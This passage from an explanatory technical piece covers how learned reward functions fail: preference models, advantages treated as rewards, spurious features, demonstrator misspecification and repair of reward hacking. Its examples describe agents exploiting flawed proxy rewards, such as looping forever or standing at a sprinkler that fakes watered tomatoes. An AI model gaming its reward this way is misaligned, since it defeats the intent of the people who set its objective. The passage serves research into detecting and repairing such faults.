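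Under the regret model, people judge the decision and ignore the outcome. They would prefer the risky action even in a clip where it loses, so their preference would show directly that the gamble is worth taking. It is uncertain whether people do this, and many would surely call a losing bet a mistake. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that the instructions influence which they judge. Asking people to compare the gamble itself with the safe option, before they see any result, would avoid this uncertainty.

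The team also tested risky choices in small grids with one safe exit worth 50 and one or more risky exits. Each condition had ten tasks and 3,000 pairs of clips per task. When the risky exit gave 1,000 or −50 with equal probability, an agent should have taken it, but the partial-return model produced a near-optimal policy in none of the ten tasks, with or without noise in the labels. When the risky exit gave 100 or −1,000, the partial-return model failed in all ten tasks with noiseless labels and succeeded in all ten with noisy ones, while the regret model succeeded in every task under every condition.

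If a low score comes from how the learned reward function values risk, the problem should disappear when the evaluator removes chance from the environment. If the agent still does badly when every action has a certain outcome, the way the function values risk can't be the whole explanation.

### When the learned function is not a reward

In their 2023 sequel, Knox and colleagues ask what happens if people's preferences reflect regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. This mismatch is probably common, since most algorithms assume partial return and people's preferences seem to fit that assumption poorly.

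The algorithm looks for a function whose sum over a clip explains the preferences. With preferences based on regret, that function is the optimal advantage,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

The advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. For the robot that loses 1 point per step, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, because the robot uses one move to step away and another to return.

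Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, because the advantage equals, on average, the true reward after potential shaping with V* as the potential. The shaping also explains the faster learning mentioned earlier, since the immediate reward already indicates the best action. This may be why methods built on the wrong preference model often work well.

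The problem is that the learned function only approximates the advantage. Suppose the estimate is 1.5 too high everywhere. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so a robot that keeps stepping back and forth gains 1 point per round trip and never finishes. If the estimate is 0.5 too low, every step earns a negative reward, so the robot still goes to the goal.

The sequel predicts that an agent trained on the learned function will never finish if any loop (a path that returns to its starting state) has a positive total under that function. It also predicts that the agent will finish, even when it shouldn't, if every loop has a negative total. The sequel compares such agents with a simpler policy that takes the action with the highest learned value in each state. In 1,080 runs over 90 small tasks, the two performed differently in 75, and the prediction was right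 about which did better in 73 of those. Both policies were near-optimal in the other two.

This test is easy to run because the simpler policy needs no training. Adding a constant to the function also doesn't change that policy. If the simpler policy does well and the trained agent does badly, people's preferences probably contained the right information, but the algorithm used an advantage as if it were a reward. Including clips that end early reduces this error by moving the highest value in each state closer to 0, but doesn't remove it.

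The reassuring result about the exact advantage depends on people taking account of where the clip started. Subtracting V*(s) makes the learned function a shaped version of the true reward. If people notice only that a clip ends somewhere promising, r̂ rewards the agent for being in promising states. In that case, judging steps by future reward can lead to the worst possible policy, as Marklund and colleagues found.

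Real people may fall in between. When the team fitted a more flexible model to the 1,812 human preferences, the loss fell to 0.55. Relative to the reward inside the clip, people gave the value of its final state a weight of 0.94, but the value of its starting state only 0.53. Suppose people judged single moves with these weights in the delivery task. The cells one and two moves from the destination have values of 50 and 49. Driving between them would earn a learned reward of about 19 one way and 20 the other, while entering the destination would earn 23.5 once and end the run. The van would therefore drive back and forth between the two cells forever. With weights of exactly 1, each round trip would lose 2 points, so the van would make its delivery.

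The sequel also suggests that the scores from chatbot reward models can be interpreted as advantages instead of rewards. Developers usually treat each reply as a complete task, even in the middle of a conversation, which amounts to setting γ to 0. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a reply can affect the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already includes those later effects, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. But adding up such scores over a conversation, as if they were rewards, would risk the same errors as in the grid tasks. Comparisons of single replies can't determine which discount factor to use, because γ has no effect on them under the partial-return model.

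### Features that only accompany the reward

A reward can also fit its training data almost perfectly by relying on the wrong feature. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A learned reward may favour braking when the light is on, although the light is never the reason to brake.

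They looked for such errors in neural networks trained to predict the true reward from an expert's moves. One network learned from a grid, shown as an 11-by-11 image, where the goal block appears at random in one of two corners. The agent earns 1 for moving onto the block and covering it, and 0 otherwise. To predict this reward, the network should have compared the images before and after each move.

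A saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output, revealed that the network mostly ignored the first image. The team guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, giving 1 if no goal block was visible after the move and 0 if one was. They tested this with images that never occur in the game. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the block, close to 0 when the agent reached one of two blocks, and strongly negative when there were many blocks.

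The network had learned the wrong rule, but the rule did little harm in a new environment that always had two goal blocks. There, r̂ was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Agents trained on r̂ earned almost the same true return as agents trained on r. The rule would do serious damage if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals when touched, because the agent would go to that object and earn no true reward.

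Like any direct comparison of reward values, the method therefore finds changes in the output that may or may not affect behaviour. Michaud and colleagues suggest that measures like EPIC, which ignore some harmless changes, could be a starting point for better tools.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the team found that the learned reward depended mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns points. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the reward depended mainly on the ball. The team then removed the display from both games and trained new agents on the previously learned rewards.

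| Game | Agent trained on r | Agent trained on r̂ | r̂ as a share of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, with score display | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, without | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, with score display | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, without | 934 | 540 | 58% |

When the display disappeared from Seaquest, the return of the agent trained on r̂ fell by 24%, while that of the reference agent, trained on the true reward, fell by 47%. Relative to the reference, r̂ therefore did better without the display than with it. Its output had become much noisier, but it could still train an agent. An evaluator who had not retrained the reference would have wrongly attributed the 24% drop to r̂'s reliance on the display.

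A plausible saliency map, however, is weak evidence that a reward is good. In Breakout, the map highlighted the sensible feature, and removing the display did not change the reward's output, yet agents trained on that reward earned less than 40% of the reference return in both versions.

Saliency maps are most useful for suggesting which feature to test. The evaluator can then edit that feature in a few inputs to see how r̂ responds. After that, the evaluator can change the feature in the environment and train some agents on r̂ and others on r. Only this last step shows whether r̂'s response to the feature lowers true return.

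### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

When a reward function is learned from demonstrations, an assumption about how people's actions follow from what they want takes the place of the preference model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies three common assumptions. The demonstrator may act optimally, choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)), or maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The second is called Boltzmann rationality, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Real people usually fit none of these assumptions.

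They call an assumed model ε-robust to the demonstrator's real behaviour if every reward the algorithm could infer is within a distance ε of the true one. The definition also requires that the assumed model could have produced the observed behaviour, and that the inferred reward stays within ε of the true one when the assumed model is correct. They measure the distance with a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 1. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), could only classify a learned reward as equivalent to the true one or not, so it treated tiny and disastrous errors alike.

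Their main conclusion is that very mild errors in the assumed model can cause very large errors in the reward. For example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 goes left 51% of the time and right 49%. The algorithm infers that left is better by log(51/49), or 0.04. If the observed figures are 49% and 51% instead, it infers that right is better by 0.04. A change of two percentage points reverses the inferred reward, and the STARC distance between the two versions is the maximum.

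The example also shows why this result may sound worse than it is. STARC ignores the scale of a reward, so it treats a reversed preference of 0.04 like a reversed preference of 40. If the person was almost indifferent, choosing the wrong option loses almost no reward in absolute terms. The result shows that we can't assume a small modelling error is safe, though a typical error may not be disastrous.

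An error in a single parameter, such as the discount rate, can matter too. For example, a person might choose between a reward of 1 now, a reward of 2 after ten steps, and nothing. If their discount rate is γ = 0.9, the delayed reward is worth only 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 to them now, so they usually take the immediate one. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.99 would infer from the same choices that the delayed reward is 0.70 / 0.99¹⁰ = 0.77, and so wrongly rank it below the immediate reward.

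In the original task, an agent trained on r̂ with γ = 0.99 takes the immediate reward, which is optimal under the person's own discounting, so it gets a perfect score. If someone later offers both items at once, the agent picks the one worth 1 and gets half the available reward.

One remedy is to learn how people behave along with what they want, but this requires extra information, such as tasks where the evaluator already knows what the person is trying to do. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a single dataset can't determine both, even for an algorithm that favours simple explanations. For example, a person who walks past a cake may dislike cake or may not have noticed it.

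For the same reason, the best test uses a demonstrator whose reward the evaluator has chosen. The evaluator writes a program that pursues this reward with some human-like flaw, such as stronger discounting or occasional random actions, and gives its behaviour to the learning algorithm. If the regret is small without the flaw and large with it, the method is sensitive to that flaw. When no true reward is available, the evaluator can check the result by repeating the inference on the real data with several values of γ and β. If the best policy changes a lot, the result depends on an unverified assumption.

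### Repairing a few transitions

In many well-known cases of reward hacking, the reward is mostly sensible but pays far too much for one kind of behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR, for such cases. It keeps a reward that someone has written by hand and learns a correction from preferences,

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where g is a neural network that starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

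1. Train a policy on the current r̂.
2. Pair its runs with runs of a reference policy, which can be mediocre.
3. Collect preferences between the paired runs.
4. Refit g to all the preferences so far.

Comparing the two policies directs the labels to whatever the trained agent is currently exploiting. The loss for g adds two penalties to the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The first penalises any correction to pairs of runs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. The second applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly and penalises corrections to the preferred run. To fit such a preference, g therefore incurs a smaller penalty by lowering the reward of the other run than by raising the reward of the preferred one. Both penalties weaken with more data.

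The team tested PBRR on traffic, pandemic and blood glucose tasks like those Pan and colleagues used, plus a small grid world. In the traffic task the proxy was average speed, and in the pandemic task it left out the political cost of lockdowns. In the glucose task the proxy was the cost of treatment and the true reward was the patient's health, whereas in the earlier glucose result cost was the true reward. A simulated labeller provided 361 preferences per round for traffic, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic. It compared whole runs by their true return, except in the glucose task, where the team split each run into three equal segments and the labeller compared those.

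In every task, the repaired rewards trained policies that beat the reference policy. After two rounds of preferences, PBRR was well ahead of every alternative in the glucose and pandemic tasks. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, fitting a correction with the ordinary loss, and keeping the unrepaired proxy but penalising departures from the reference policy. In the traffic task, learning from scratch did as well as PBRR after two rounds. No alternative beat PBRR in any task after the first round. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

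The grid world shows what the special loss contributes. A robot has to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. With the ordinary loss, g raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, so the robot copied that policy and never looked for the remaining tomatoes. Learning from scratch also failed. After 1,800 preferences, r̂ rewarded every visit to a tomato, and the robot stayed at one tomato.

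PBRR can also stop too early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a task with a single choice among four options, and the numbers below illustrate it. The reference policy always picks C.

| Option | True reward | Proxy reward | After one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The first agent picks A. People prefer C to A, so the correction lowers A below C. The next agent picks D, which people also prefer to C. The proxy already ranks D above C, so nothing changes, and the agent never tries B. Regret falls from 10 to 5 and stays there. This result fits the team's proof that, if preferences are noiseless and reflect regret, a policy that has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference policy, which may still be far from optimal.

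The team then trained new policies on the final repaired rewards with different random seeds, and the rewards worked reliably. When they trained for longer than during the repair, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments, but the glucose policy eventually got worse. The repaired glucose reward evidently still contained an error that only a more thoroughly trained agent could exploit, so its good score was valid only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

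### What a successful repair proves

If a small correction to the proxy turns a bad policy into a good one, and the old policy was optimal for the original proxy, then that proxy was misspecified, because a better policy exists. This is much weaker evidence of where the error was, and the part that was corrected may not be the original fault.

In the three-state example from the first section, a stepping stone has a reward of +5 instead of −1, and the agent stays there instead of moving on to a goal worth 100. The obvious repair is to lower the stone's reward below about 0.99. Raising the goal's reward from 100 to 510 also works, because a full circuit then averages 515/102 ≈ 5.05 per step, slightly more than the 5 for staying. The agent then behaves perfectly, even though the repair has made a correct reward wrong by 410.

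PBRR would favour the first repair, because its loss penalises raising rewards more than lowering them. A mostly negative correction is therefore partly a result of the method and only weak evidence that the proxy's rewards were too high. The glucose task confirms this. Its proxy penalised good treatment for being expensive, so it gave the best policies too little reward. PBRR still outperformed every alternative there, although the assumption behind its loss was false.

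An evaluator can learn more by splitting the correction. Suppose the suspect transitions are those where cars park on the ramp. The evaluator trains one agent with g applied only to those transitions and another with g applied only to the rest. If the first agent does well and the second still parks, the correction to parking is sufficient and necessary within this repair. A different repair might still have worked without it, as raising the goal's reward did.

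Changing the environment is a stronger test, because a repair that restores good behaviour may be just large enough for the original conditions. If the stone's reward drops from 5 to 0.9, the agent leaves the stone and earns the best possible true return, so its regret is 0. But if leaving the common state then becomes ten times harder, a circuit takes about 1,002 steps and averages only 0.10 per step under the repaired reward. Staying on the stone gives 0.9 per step, so the agent stays there again, and its true return is again the worst possible. The version with the raised goal fails in the same way. With the correct reward of −1, the agent would still leave the stone.
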